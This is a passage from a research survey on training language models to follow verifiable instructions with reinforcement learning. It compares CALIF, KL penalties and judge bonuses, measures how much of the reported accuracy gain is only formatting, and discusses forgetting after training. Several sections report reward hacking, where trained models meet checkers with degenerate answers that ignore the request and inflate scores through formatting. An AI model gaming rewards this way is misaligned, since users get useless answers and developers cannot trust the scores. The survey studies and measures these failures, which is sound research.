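Across five configurations, CALIF raised average compliance from 26.98 to 34.64 and left quality almost unchanged, at 4.59 compared with 4.51. Where the model passed both before and after training, quality rose by 0.01 points instead of falling by 1.26. GPT-5.6 Sol also compared CALIF's responses with those from ordinary IF-RLVR, in both orders to cancel any preference for the first response. CALIF won 1,065 of the 1,500 comparisons and lost 222.

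GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains why a bonus of only 0.1 makes such a difference. If all eight responses to a prompt comply and four earn the bonus, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whatever the size of the bonus. This would also explain why quality held up at every bonus the team tried, from 0.001 to 1.

The team also tried giving the bonus to responses that a language-model judge rated above average. With the stronger of two judges, Tülu 3 8B reached a quality of 5.43 and compliance of 26.9, compared with 5.23 and 29.8 under CALIF. The judge-based bonus had an advantage on quality because training used the same scoring instructions as the test. CALIF takes less compute, since it needs at most one extra pass through a model already in memory. But it relies on the original model answering requests well, and it does little to reward improvements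 on those answers.

### Why a stronger KL penalty isn't enough

The CALIF paper tested a simpler fix, raising β, the weight of the KL penalty, using seven values from 0 to 0.05 on Qwen3 1.7B. At β = 0.05, quality returned to its original 3.98, but compliance rose only from 22.22 to 23.00, a gain of two or three prompts out of 300. The CALIF method reached the same quality and raised compliance by 6.6 points.

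A KL penalty applies to every change in the model's responses, including those needed to satisfy the constraint. It doesn't distinguish a full answer from four bare words if both have the right separators. CALIF's range does, because it depends on how well the response fits the request without the constraint.

In theory, β = 0.05 should still allow compliance to rise substantially. A model that passes a prompt 22% of the time can reach 41% with a divergence of only about 0.09, if the relative odds of its passing answers stay the same. This would add 0.19 to the reward and incur a penalty of less than 0.005. Since compliance barely rose in practice, training probably changes the model far more than it has to, and a penalty strong enough to prevent the damage also prevents most of the learning. This is again an inference from a sweep of one small model.

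Other evidence supports this. Guo and colleagues found that without the intent check, hack rates stayed high even with a KL penalty, while CALIF largely preserved quality without the penalty (β = 0). *Olmo 3* reports that removing the penalty doesn't lead to over-optimisation. Quality fell in the released models, which casts some doubt on that claim but doesn't show that keeping the penalty would have prevented the fall.

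### The price in compliance

Each way of protecting quality gave up some of the compliance that training with checkers alone had gained:

| Method | Model and benchmark | Before | Checkers only | With protection | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model bonus | Tülu 3 8B, IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 | 24% |
| Intent check | Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 72.6 | 90.0 | 83.7 | 64% |
| LIFT-Train | Qwen2.5 7B, IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 | 5% |
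| CALIF | Average of five, IFBench | 27.0 | 44.9 | 34.6 | 43% |
| KL penalty of 0.05 | Qwen3 1.7B, IFBench | 22.2 | 41.4 | 23.0 | 4% |

The figures in the last column can't be compared as a ranking, because the training data overlaps with the test constraints to different degrees. The intent check is tested on constraints that also appear in its training prompts, which favors it. LIFT-Train contains few constraints like IFBench's, so its low figure is little evidence of how much content criteria reduce performance on constraints.

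Some of the lost compliance also came from answers no user would accept, such as "China" and "config", which count towards the scores in the middle column. The results were different on tests that cover the request as well as the constraints. The CALIF team ran three such tests, with nine measures in all, on each of the five configurations. Ordinary IF-RLVR beat the original model in only 14 of the 45 comparisons, while CALIF beat it in 40. IF-RLVR lowered ComplexBench's score for useful and factual answers in all five configurations, including a drop from 58.9 to 50.0 for Tülu 3 8B.

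On AdvancedIF's single-message prompts, whose criteria also cover the request, Tülu 3 8B's pass rate was 27.7% before training, 28.4% after IF-RLVR and 32.9% after CALIF. For Qwen3 1.7B without reasoning, the figures were 18.1%, 12.4% and 19.3%. CALIF did better than IF-RLVR in all five configurations, even though its IFBench scores were lower on average.

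## How much of the accuracy gained is only better formatting?

Training with checkers can raise the score while lowering response quality. On tasks with known answers, it can also raise the score without improving the answers. A program usually grades these tasks, and if it can't find the answer in the response, it marks the response wrong even when the answer is correct. A model that learns to put its answers where the program can find them will score higher, even if it solves no more problems than before. Reinforcement learning on maths tends to teach this, because the program that computes the reward also has to find the answer.

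### Splitting the score in two

The measured accuracy of a model is a product:

measured accuracy = share of responses with a readable answer × accuracy among those responses

Suppose a grading program can read 70% of a model's answers before training and 98% afterwards, and 60% of the readable answers are correct both times. The score rises from 42% (0.70 × 0.60) to 58.8% (0.98 × 0.60). If 60% of the unreadable answers were also correct, the model was right 60% of the time before and after training, and the entire 16.8-point gain comes from formatting.

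The formula alone can't show how much of the gain is only better formatting. Some unreadable responses contain no answer, for example because the model kept writing until it reached the length limit. If training teaches the model to finish, the share of readable responses rises just as it would with better formatting, but the model also answers more questions. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to check the unreadable responses for answers that the program missed.

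Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, did this for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Their prompt told the model to write its final answer after four hash signs. A strict program accepted only a number in that position, while a lenient one fell back on the last number in the response. They trained each model with GRPO for 100 steps:

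| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.1 | 75.4 | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 10.2 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 5.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 65.6 | 85.4 | 19.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.7 | 91.6 | 13.9 | −0.2 |

Qwen2.5 1.5B became almost seven times as accurate under strict scoring but gained less than five points under lenient scoring. Rewording the prompt raised the untrained model's strict score from 11.1 to 54.4, so two thirds of the strict gain was available without training. The smaller lenient gains are probably real, because a third grading program gave similar ones, with 95% intervals that excluded zero for every model except Qwen2.5 7B.

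### Maths training and general knowledge

Developers often report that a model trained only on maths also improves in other subjects, and take this as evidence that it has learned to reason better in general. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of this kind of gain comes from formatting.

Models trained on maths usually learn to write the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around it. One of Lyu's examples is a multiple-choice question about a runner's average speed. The base model Qwen2.5 7B ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the version trained with reinforcement learning ends with `\boxed{B}`. Both answers are right, but a grading program that accepts only boxed answers marks the base model wrong.

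Lyu compared published base models with versions that other researchers had trained from them using only reinforcement learning. Of the seven pairs in the main study, four showed a clear gain outside maths that Lyu could analyse. Their base models were Qwen2.5-Math 7B (in two pairs), Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The models answered up to 500 questions from each of three multiple-choice tests. MMLU and MMLU-Pro cover many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge covers school science. Lyu used two prompts, one that asked for the answer's letter in a box and one that didn't request a format.

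Lyu then graded the same responses twice, first with answer-finding programs copied from public code and then with a new program that treats both models alike. The new program accepts a letter in a box or after a phrase such as "the answer is". *Format gain* is the part of the accuracy gain that disappears under the new program.

Accuracy rose by an average of 22.5 points when graded by the public programs and by 4.0 points when graded by the new program. Formatting therefore accounted for 82% of the gain measured by the public programs (95% interval 77% to 87%). Among the responses that the new program could read, 29.5% of those from base models and 66.9% of those from trained models contained a box. On ordinary maths problems, where both kinds of model boxed nearly every answer, programs that read only the box showed almost no gain from formatting.

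The 82% depends on several choices:

| What was measured | Share of the gain due to format |
|---|---|
| Main result | 82% |
| Only the prompt that asks for a box | 79% |
| Only the prompt that doesn't | 86% |
| All comparisons with a non-zero gain, including losses | 75% |
| Language models as readers, instead of the new program | 77% |
| Only gains found by a public program that also reads letters in the text | 56% |
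| A larger pair, Qwen2.5 32B | 2% |

The main result includes only comparisons in which a public program found a clearly positive gain. This probably favours cases with a large format gain, and the share due to formatting drops to 75% without that restriction. Language models read 2,720 responses without knowing the correct answers or which model had written each response. No person has checked the responses.

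The exception in the last row fits Lyu's explanation. The untrained 32B model already used a box in 99.2% of its responses when asked for one, and the trained version used one in only 14.8% when not asked. The two models therefore differed little in where they put their answers, and nearly all of the gain remained. But this is a single pair of models with nine usable comparisons, from a different laboratory with a different training recipe, so model size may not be the reason.

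The grading program can affect the measured gain more than the training does. When Qwen2.5 7B was tested on ARC-Challenge with the prompt that asks for a box, accuracy rose by 30.6 points according to the programs that read only the box, and by 9.8 according to Lyu's. It rose by only 1.0 with the program from the Qwen2.5-Math project, which also reads letters in the text, and fell by 1.8 with OpenAI's simple-evals, which looks for a line such as "Answer: B". Even 9.8 is probably too high, because the language-model readers found the model equally accurate before and after training, at 90%, on a sample of 80 of these questions.

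None of these figures shows how much of a published gain is due to format, because Lyu wrote the prompts and used some of the programs on tests they weren't designed for. The researchers who trained the four pairs report using a script based on the more forgiving Qwen2.5-Math program. But the same error could affect other published results. Lyu found 17 results on multiple-choice tests outside the training domain in 18 recent releases. At least 13 of those results relied on a program that extracts the answer from the text.

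### Rewarding the format alone

Researchers can also train a model with a reward for format only and measure how much its accuracy rises. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math 7B whenever its response contained a non-empty box, whether the answer inside was right or wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 13.8 points from 49.4%. With a reward for correct answers, it rose by 29.1 points.

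The format reward also changed how the model solved problems, so its results don't show that half of the usual gain is formatting. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math 7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After 150 steps with the format reward, 93% of its responses contained Python. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only in responses without Python, the gain disappeared. At least part of the 13.8 points came from the change of method. Boxing the answer may still have helped, because the new rule also discouraged the model's more accurate method, which could have offset any benefit.

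The gain didn't require training either. Making the untrained model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points. In an essay on seven reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise the comparisons between trained and untrained models. In most of the papers, the untrained models scored well below their results in official or standardised evaluations. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could therefore produce some of the reported gains without changing the model.

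Qwen2.5-Math 7B is also an unusual model. Random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, more than the format reward did, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. It may have seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites an experiment in which the model was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random and format-only rewards cause Qwen2.5 models to recall memorised answers instead of reasoning. A format reward can therefore raise accuracy for reasons largely unrelated to format.

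It is still a useful baseline for other methods. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded models for being confident, without telling them the correct answers. To check that this method, called RENT, did more than teach formatting, they also trained the same six models with a format reward. These are the average scores of the six models:

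| Benchmark | Untrained | Format reward | RENT | Format gain as a share of RENT's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.3 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 30% |
| MATH-500 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 63.8 | 38% |
| AMC (competition maths) | 31.5 | 34.7 | 38.6 | 45% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 7.2 | 9.7 | 12.8 | 44% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 23.5 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 66% |

RENT beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, so it seems to add something beyond better formatting. But the format reward beat the untrained model in all 30, and its total gain was about half of RENT's. That share was largest on GPQA, the only multiple-choice benchmark of the five, which fits Lyu's results.

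Some of the gain in the "Format reward" column may not come from formatting. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B with random rewards, and its scores on all five benchmarks were within 0.4 points of those with the format reward. The model may already have used the right format almost every time, in which case neither reward taught it much and the gain came from something else in the training or evaluation. The baseline is still useful because a new method should do better than a nearly uninformative reward.

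### Gains that remain

Some improvements are too large to be mostly formatting. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with the model from which Nvidia had trained it. The comparison used Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that software can generate and grade. ProRL had been trained on Reasoning Gym and generally used the expected format, but the original model often didn't. For instance, it put spaces between the letters of a palindrome, or wrote "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" when the answer should have been only the right-hand side.

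Wu and colleagues made the format instructions clearer and wrote rules to find and repair badly formatted answers before grading. After these corrections, ProRL still solved 96% of the hard graph-colouring puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the original model. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both models solved all of them. Training therefore made correct answers far more reliable, but it didn't make any of these puzzles newly solvable. The repair rules may have missed some errors, and Wu and colleagues suggest that better formatting could explain part of the gains on a few other puzzles.

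The length of training also matters. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on maths and graded its answers with the format requirement (strict accuracy) and without it (lenient accuracy). Short training mostly taught the model to put its answer in the required tags. The researchers produced nearly the same effect without training by strengthening a few internal features linked to elements such as line breaks and answer markers. This raised the untrained model's strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%, while its lenient accuracy changed only modestly.

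When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps, however, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. By then, 98.3% of responses had the right tags, and strict accuracy was also 40.8%. The model learned the format early and improved at maths more slowly, so a study that stops after 100 steps will tend to measure mostly gains from formatting.

Rewards for correct answers also have effects that format rewards don't. In *Spurious Rewards*, they still improved Qwen2.5-Math 7B when responses containing Python earned no reward. They also did clearly better on AIME 2025, whose problems are too recent for the models to have memorised. The other rewards changed accuracy there by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The AIME result is weaker evidence against formatting than it seems, because better formatting can't add many points on a very hard test. If 5% of readable answers are correct, raising the readable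 share from 70% to 98% adds only 1.4 points.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses the same lenient program to extract answers from both models' responses. The program should accept any clearly stated answer, but it shouldn't guess. In a pilot study, Lyu tried a program that fell back on loose patterns. It extracted an "answer" where none was stated in 10.0% of the base model's responses and 4.2% of the trained model's. In one of the main study's comparisons, using this program lowered the estimated share of the accuracy gain due to formatting from 88% to 55%.

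Even a careful program can miss answers. For a Llama 3.1 8B pair, Lyu's new program showed a 19-point loss in accuracy after training, because the trained model had started to state its answers in ways the program didn't recognise. Among the responses the program could read, the trained model was slightly more accurate (75.5% compared with 73.8%). Researchers should report each model's accuracy alongside the share of its responses that the program could read. Where possible, they can also score format and content separately, as the ReFF study did for subtitles.

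For a fair comparison, the untrained model should also get a clear prompt and perhaps a worked example. Comparing against a run with a format-only reward then shows how much a new reward adds. Finally, researchers should publish the models' responses. Lyu re-graded existing responses on a laptop, so anyone who had them could repeat the work with another grading program. Chandak and colleagues also ask for the trained models, which would let others try different prompts.

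### When the format is what the user needs

When software has to read the answer, a correct answer in the wrong place is as useless to the user as a wrong one. In the example at the start, training helps such a user by raising the number of usable correct answers from 42 to almost 59 in every hundred, even though the model is no better at solving problems. A clearer prompt or a program that accepts more answer formats might achieve the same gain with less effort.

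The benefit also depends on whether the user wants the format the model practised. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to box its answers, then asked it to mark them with hash signs instead. Before training, the model complied 95.5% of the time. Compliance fell by 35 to 74 points in four of five training runs and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth. In the four runs where it fell, nearly all the responses without hash signs had a box. Software that looks for hash signs would therefore have found far fewer answers after most of these runs, and a benchmark that asks for a box would not have detected the problem.

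## Does training for compliance lower accuracy on other tasks?

Training a model to obey word limits can damage its arithmetic or its recall of facts, even if no training prompt involves them, because the model uses the same parameters for every task. Researchers call this *forgetting*. The reported losses in maths and knowledge after compliance training are mostly small, but the effect on open-ended chat ranges from a large fall in performance to a large gain.

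### Tülu 3 on four benchmarks

Pyatkin and colleagues tested Tülu 3 8B on maths (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU), difficult reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH) and chat (AlpacaEval), before and after IF-RLVR. The last column shows scores for the finished Tülu 3, whose own RLVR stage combined constraints with maths problems.

| | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | DPO model after IF-RLVR | DPO model after Tülu 3's own RLVR |
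|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 83.2 | 87.6 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| BBH | 69.7 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 12.4 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 34.5 |

The 1.1-point loss on GSM8K is about 15 of the test's 1,319 problems, which could easily be chance. The 2.3-point loss on MMLU is more likely to be real, since it is over 300 of roughly 14,000 questions. It cancels most of the gain from DPO. We can't tell from the scores whether the model lost knowledge or only states its answers less readably. Both losses are small compared with the 12-point fall on AlpacaEval, a fall that fits the evidence that trained models neglect the request.

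The same paper reports low scores for Qwen2.5 7B after IF-RLVR: 15.3 on GSM8K, 59.4 on MMLU, 26.0 on BBH and 1.1 on AlpacaEval. Pyatkin and colleagues give no scores from before the training, so these results can't show whether it lowered accuracy. They trained the model straight after pretraining, before it had learned to answer questions as a chat model does, so its scores could be low even if IF-RLVR caused no loss.

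### Two recipes that include a judge

In VERIF, Peng and colleagues combined code checks with a language-model judge and tested both of their models on seven general benchmarks. These included MT-Bench, a chat test scored out of 10; Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems; MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; and DROP, a reading comprehension test.

| | Tülu 3 8B SFT: before | After | DeepSeek 7B: before | After |
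|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 7.9 | 22.0 | 16.6 | 15.5 |
| MT-Bench | 6.3 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| GSM8K | 78.8 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 11.4 | 12.4 | 35.0 | 33.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.4 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 54.8 |
| BBH | 67.4 | 67.9 | 21.5 | 32.2 |
| DROP | 58.3 | 59.5 | 74.0 | 75.6 |

Eleven of the 14 scores rose, and none fell by more than 1.4 points. Better reasoning probably doesn't account for all of the 11-point gain on BBH. A model that solves 87% of GSM8K but only 21.5% of BBH may well be losing points because its answers are unfinished or hard for the grading program to find.

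Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score nearly tripled in Peng and colleagues' experiment but fell by a third in Pyatkin and colleagues'. Peng and colleagues started from the SFT model, which had no gains from preference training to lose. Their judge also rewarded style and content, which a checker alone does not measure. Either difference could explain the opposite results.

Guo and colleagues, whose IFDECORATOR adds an intent check to the reward, report an average over 12 general benchmarks that cover knowledge, maths and coding, among other things:

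| Model | IFEval: before | After | General average: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.6 | 83.7 | 66.95 | 67.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.9 | 80.2 | 56.44 | 57.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2 | 85.4 | 83.39 | 83.28 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.5 | 87.4 | 75.32 | 75.28 |

No model's MATH-500 score changed by more than half a point, so the average does not conceal a larger loss in maths, although gains and losses on other benchmarks could still offset each other. Compliance can therefore improve by several points without a measurable loss of accuracy.

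It doesn't happen automatically, though. When Guo and colleagues changed one part of the recipe at a time, most of the changes pushed Qwen2.5 7B's general average below its starting point:

| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.6 | 67.0 |
| Full recipe | 83.7 | 67.2 |
| Without removing maths, logic and code prompts | 79.3 | 62.4 |
| Judge answers one question instead of a checklist | 79.5 | 64.0 |
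| 7B judge instead of 32B | 81.9 | 64.7 |
| With a KL penalty | 82.6 | 65.9 |
| Without removing prompts that are too hard | 79.1 | 66.5 |

The weaker judging set-ups lowered accuracy on other tasks by two to three points, so errors in the reward seem to harm performance on those tasks as well as compliance. Training with the KL penalty, which should limit forgetting, gave slightly worse results than training without it. Each row appears to come from a single run, so a difference of about a point may be noise.

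### Mixing constraints with other tasks

Tülu 3's own RLVR stage, which was half maths, raised GSM8K by 3.3 points and AlpacaEval by 1, and lowered MMLU by only half a point. The maths may have protected accuracy, or the stage may have done little damage because it changed the model less, as it improved compliance far less than IF-RLVR did. Training on the same constraint prompts with and without the maths would help separate these explanations.

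Olmo 3's developers also added code and chat to the training mixture. In one comparison, reinforcement learning after DPO slightly raised the average over ten benchmarks. Since Olmo 3's training also rewards correct maths and code, this average could rise even if the constraint prompts did some harm. The mixture didn't reliably prevent losses in chat, since the 32B reasoning model's AlpacaEval score still fell.

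Including maths problems in the training mixture is likely to help only if the reward depends on the answer. In Tülu 3, the maths problems had known answers, and the model earned a reward only for getting them right. Guo and colleagues added constraints to maths, logic and code prompts and relied on a judge to assess everything else. Keeping these prompts in the training data led to their worst result, the fall to 62.4. They suggest that the model learned from incorrect signals on tasks that need specialist knowledge or complex reasoning. A wrong solution in the right format can presumably earn the full reward if the judge misses the error.

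### The alignment tax

Researchers worried about this kind of loss before IF-RLVR. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) traces the term *alignment tax* to two 2022 papers, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Both companies had trained models with RLHF, and the term meant the resulting loss of performance on other tasks. OpenAI also found that the KL penalty reduced such losses.

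More recent preference training doesn't always lower accuracy on other tasks. In the Tülu 3 table above, DPO raised scores by eight points on GSM8K and almost three on MMLU, and lowered them by one point on BBH. In some newer models, the clearer drop was in compliance itself. Nemotron-Cascade, for example, lost 21 points on IFEval.

One remedy is *weight averaging*. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes how Lin and colleagues interpolated between the versions of a model from before and after RLHF. Each parameter θ of the new model is

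θ = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

With α = 0.5, a parameter that training moved from 0.80 to 0.90 ends up at 0.85. Averaging requires no further training, so a developer can try several values of α and keep the one that best balances compliance with accuracy on other tasks.

Averaging the models is more than a compromise only if it keeps most of the new skill and recovers most of the old ones. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *CapTrack* by applying TIES, a more elaborate merging method, to models they had fine-tuned with SFT on legal text. More weight on the fine-tuned model improved legal performance but increased forgetting, and less weight did the reverse. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, gave the same trade-off. IF-RLVR might behave differently because its largest loss is in chat rather than knowledge, but none of the studies above tried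 averaging on it.

### SFT, DPO and online reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues ran the most relevant comparison of training methods, because one of their target tasks was following IFEval's constraints. They used 13,000 of the Tülu 3 prompts and gave GRPO a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The SFT models imitated correct responses by Llama 3.3 70B. The fourth column shows the average loss, in points, on tasks the models weren't trained on. Those tasks were MMLU, two kinds of maths and two safety tests, so the average doesn't measure accuracy alone.

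| Model | Method | Gain on constraints | Loss on other tasks | AlpacaEval: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 41.6 | 23.5 |
| | GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 41.6 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SFT | 24.2 | 5.6 | 36.5 | 22.5 |
| | GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 36.5 | 35.2 |

SFT taught the constraints better than GRPO but harmed other abilities far more. GRPO left chat performance almost unchanged, so reinforcement learning on constraints can avoid the drop in AlpacaEval scores that Pyatkin and colleagues found. The difference between SFT and GRPO was even larger when Chen and colleagues trained on exam questions or arithmetic puzzles instead. SFT on the puzzles reduced the AlpacaEval score to 0.0 for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen, while GRPO changed it by less than two points.

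In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty kept more of a model's old abilities than SFT did at the same score on the new task. Comparing equal scores addresses the objection that SFT forgot more only because it learned more, as it had gained more on constraints. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5 3B with different settings on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, then compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old abilities.

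Thede and colleagues compared SFT with DPO on seven models of up to 80 billion parameters, using legal and medical data. Under matched conditions, scores fell by an average of 12.7% relative to the original model after SFT, and by less than 3% after DPO. SFT lowered the Llama models' instruction-following scores by 13.5%, and DPO afterwards reduced the loss to 1.7%. In a smaller test on legal data, GRPO caused about as much forgetting as DPO on average, but some models lost more in a group of skills that includes following instructions and keeping to a format.

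They also found losses outside the usual benchmarks. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro and IFEval but 16.4% lower on tests in other languages. Stable scores on GSM8K and MMLU are therefore only partial evidence that IF-RLVR preserves other abilities. Neither Pyatkin and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues list a multilingual test among their general benchmarks.

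*Thomson* (2026) reports that the model's developers left out a separate SFT stage because it could quickly degrade general ability, even with a broad mixture of data, whereas DPO was much more robust.

Shenfeld and colleagues found an exception when they tested SimPO, a relative of DPO that also learns from pairs of responses collected in advance. Models trained with SimPO forgot about as much as those trained with SFT. The difference from DPO may come from the loss function, since DPO's loss compares the new model's probabilities with the original model's and SimPO's does not. It may also come from the training data, because SimPO's correct responses were taken from the SFT data. No experiment here separates the two explanations.

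### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far the model moves, whatever method moves it. They measure the distance on prompts from the new task, as

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = average of log(π₀(y)/π(y)) over the original model's responses

This distance is the reverse of the KL penalty in RLVR, which averages over the new model's responses. In experiments with language models, a curve based on this distance accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-recognition experiment, it accounted for 96%, while measures of how much the parameters had changed accounted for 34% to 58%.

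The image experiment also tested what causes forgetting. A small network had to respond to each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 2 and 8 were both correct for a picture of a 4. After ordinary SFT on arbitrary correct labels, the network forgot much of what it had learned about pictures of clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated the fully correct labels that were closest to the network's existing predictions. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that forgetting depends more on the target predictions than on the training algorithm, at least in a three-layer network.

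The link between how far training moves a model and how much the model forgets is weaker in larger models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B on exam questions, SFT on the model's own correct answers moved it less than SFT on the 70B model's answers (39.3 compared with 48.4) but lowered its scores on other tasks more (34.6 points compared with 28.9). *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines *circuits*, the internal components that carry out a model's existing skills. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, SFT disrupted more of these circuits than reinforcement learning did, but reinforcement learning taught the new task more slowly.

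### Learning from the model's own responses

To see why reinforcement learning would move a model less, suppose the model passes a prompt with probability p. If it kept only its passing responses, in their original proportions, each would become 1/p times as likely. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the resulting distribution is the closest to the original of all those that always pass. Its distance from the original, measured in the direction of the usual KL penalty, is log(1/p). This is 0.22 for a constraint the model already meets 80% of the time and 1.39 for one it meets 25% of the time. Harder constraints therefore require a bigger move even in the best case.

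They also show that, under some simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning ends up at the solution closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent. SFT instead pulls the model towards the responses in the data, even if they are very different from its own.

Two groups have tested this explanation by changing one part of the training method at a time. Shenfeld and colleagues removed the negative signal from failed responses, so that the model learned only from its own successes, and forgetting stayed about as low as with GRPO. Chen and colleagues replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare responses within a group. The models learned less in most cases, but forgetting stayed low except after training on constraints, when Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.7 points.

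Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to the balance between learning and forgetting, except for the Llama models trained on constraints. That exception is the most relevant result here, because it suggests that training a Llama model on its own samples may not be enough to prevent forgetting when the task is following constraints.

The samples must also be recent. When Chen and colleagues collected correct responses from Llama 3.2 1B once, before training, and used them for SFT, the model lost 6.9 points after learning constraints, compared with 1.6 under GRPO. This is surprising because those responses came from the distribution that is closest according to the proof. But the model was trained on at most five responses per prompt, so it may have learned those texts instead of the whole distribution. Collecting new responses at the start of each pass through the data removed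 most or all of the forgetting in two Qwen models, and took less computation than sampling at every step.

IF-RLVR also samples at every step, yet it can move a model far from its starting point. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, the average log-probability of Qwen3 1.7B's responses, measured under the original model without the constraint, fell from −1.50 to −5.91, which corresponds to a drop in typical token probability from 22% to 0.3%. Some of this drop is unavoidable because constraints require unusual text. But quality also fell where the model had already passed, which wouldn't have happened if training had found the compliant model closest to the original.

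### Narrow data and long training

Evidence is mixed on whether narrow training data causes forgetting. Thede and colleagues replaced their legal data with an equal amount of Tülu 3's general data and found no consistent reduction in forgetting under SFT or DPO; some skills suffered less and others more. In the data-science experiment by Shu and colleagues, SFT on prescribed procedures alone made the model worse at open tasks, and adding open tasks to the training data reversed the loss. The added tasks closely resembled the ones the model had become worse at, which may not be true of general chat data.

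The effect of training length has been tested least directly. Olmo 3's 32B reasoning model lost more of its AlpacaEval score the longer it trained, but it was learning maths, code and chat at the same time. Comparing Chen and colleagues with Pyatkin and colleagues also suggests that longer training does more harm. Chen and colleagues made roughly 200 updates (two passes through 13,000 prompts in batches of 128), and chat scores held. Runs in Pyatkin and colleagues' set-up took around 2,000 steps, and AlpacaEval fell by 12 points. The two groups also used different models and constraints, so the number of steps may not be the reason. Testing GSM8K, MMLU and AlpacaEval at regular intervals during a single IF-RLVR run would show when the losses begin, and whether a developer could stop before then and still keep most of the compliance.

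## Do formatting and reasoning compete?

A formatting instruction can lower a model's accuracy even without any training. A model that solves a maths problem in ordinary prose may get it wrong when it has to write the solution as JSON. Researchers call this loss the *format tax* and define it as accuracy with free-form answers minus accuracy with formatted ones. It is easily confused with a different effect, where training a model to reason makes it worse at following instructions. Researchers measure the format tax by giving the same model two prompts, and the other effect by comparing a model before and after training.

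### Where the claim comes from

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave five models the same tasks with and without a required format. They varied the wording of the prompts and used a language model to find the answers, so that a correct answer in an odd place still counted. These are four of the models' scores on the maths problems in GSM8K:

| Model | Ordinary text | JSON, no schema given | JSON with a schema |
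|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Invalid JSON may explain most of Claude 3 Haiku's large drop on GSM8K, since about 60% of its JSON responses didn't parse. It can't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop, because nearly all of that model's JSON was valid.

The order of the fields can also matter. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode (a setting that forces valid JSON) always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. A model writes from left to right, so it gave its answer before doing any reasoning. A developer can avoid this by requiring the "reason" field to come first.

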